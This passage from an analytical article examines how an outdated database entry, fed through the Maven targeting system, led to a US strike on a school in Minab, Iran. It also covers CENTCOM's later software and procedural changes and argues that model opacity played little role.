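Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He is probably wrong about the history of the building and its database entry, because images and dated records can settle most of it. He may be closer to the truth about the people who approved the strike. Outsiders do not know whether those officers saw the school as a separate target or as one roof among many on a base, how long anyone had the entry open, whether a warning was on the same screen, or what the officers thought their reasons were.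 The interviews may answer some of this. But the inquiry was a response to the strike, so the officers probably knew they had hit a school when investigators questioned them, and hindsight may have altered their memories.

It is also not publicly known whether anyone saved the February version of Maven or its logs. Its developers have since changed the software extensively, so running the Minab entry through the current version would not show what the officers saw.

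### What Central Command changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM now uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

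These changes address the failure that Bloomberg's sources described. A system that compares an IRGC label with a recent image of a painted playground has a good chance of detecting the conflict. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst agrees, somebody has to change the original entry, or the next planner who uses the database may again see the site listed as a naval base. Reportedly, nobody made that change after the 2019 note.

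The new checks may also make people more complacent. Some staff relied on Maven to catch stale data before it had this function, and that reliance is now easier to justify. CENTCOM could measure this by planting errors, but no such figures are public. The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm team.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because then nobody can tell whether a tool is making things better or worse. CENTCOM changed its tools while most of the people who use them had no access to the fullest account of what went wrong.

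### How much of the failure was opacity?

Nearly every account starts with the outdated record. If the analyst's note had reached the main database in 2019, the entry could have identified the building as a school seven years before the strike. The military experts Albergotti interviewed said CENTCOM would then have removed the building from the target list.

The next factors are pace and staffing, for which the evidence is less direct. They reduced the chance that somebody would catch the wrong label, but they did not create it. A reviewer with a recent image might have needed only a minute or two to see the playground, but a thousand such checks would still have taken 17 to 33 hours of staff time. CENTCOM could have made time for them by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets on the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused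 the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. The New York Times notes that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

On present evidence, model opacity explains very little of what happened at Minab. The site's label came from a database, and no public account describes a neural network inexplicably mistaking the school for a base. Even a perfect explanation of how Maven works might have shown only that the DIA listed the site as an IRGC facility. The date of that entry and a current photograph would have been far more useful. Staff also seem to have lacked a plain statement of which checks Maven had and had not made, which Palantir could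 have supplied without explaining any model.

The unpublished report could change this assessment. If Maven ranked the base highly and its display hid the age of the data, the software contributed more than the public evidence shows. Even then, the fault would lie mostly in what the designers chose to display. Secrecy has been the main obstacle for the families in Minab in finding out what happened, and the Pentagon could remove much of it by publishing the report.
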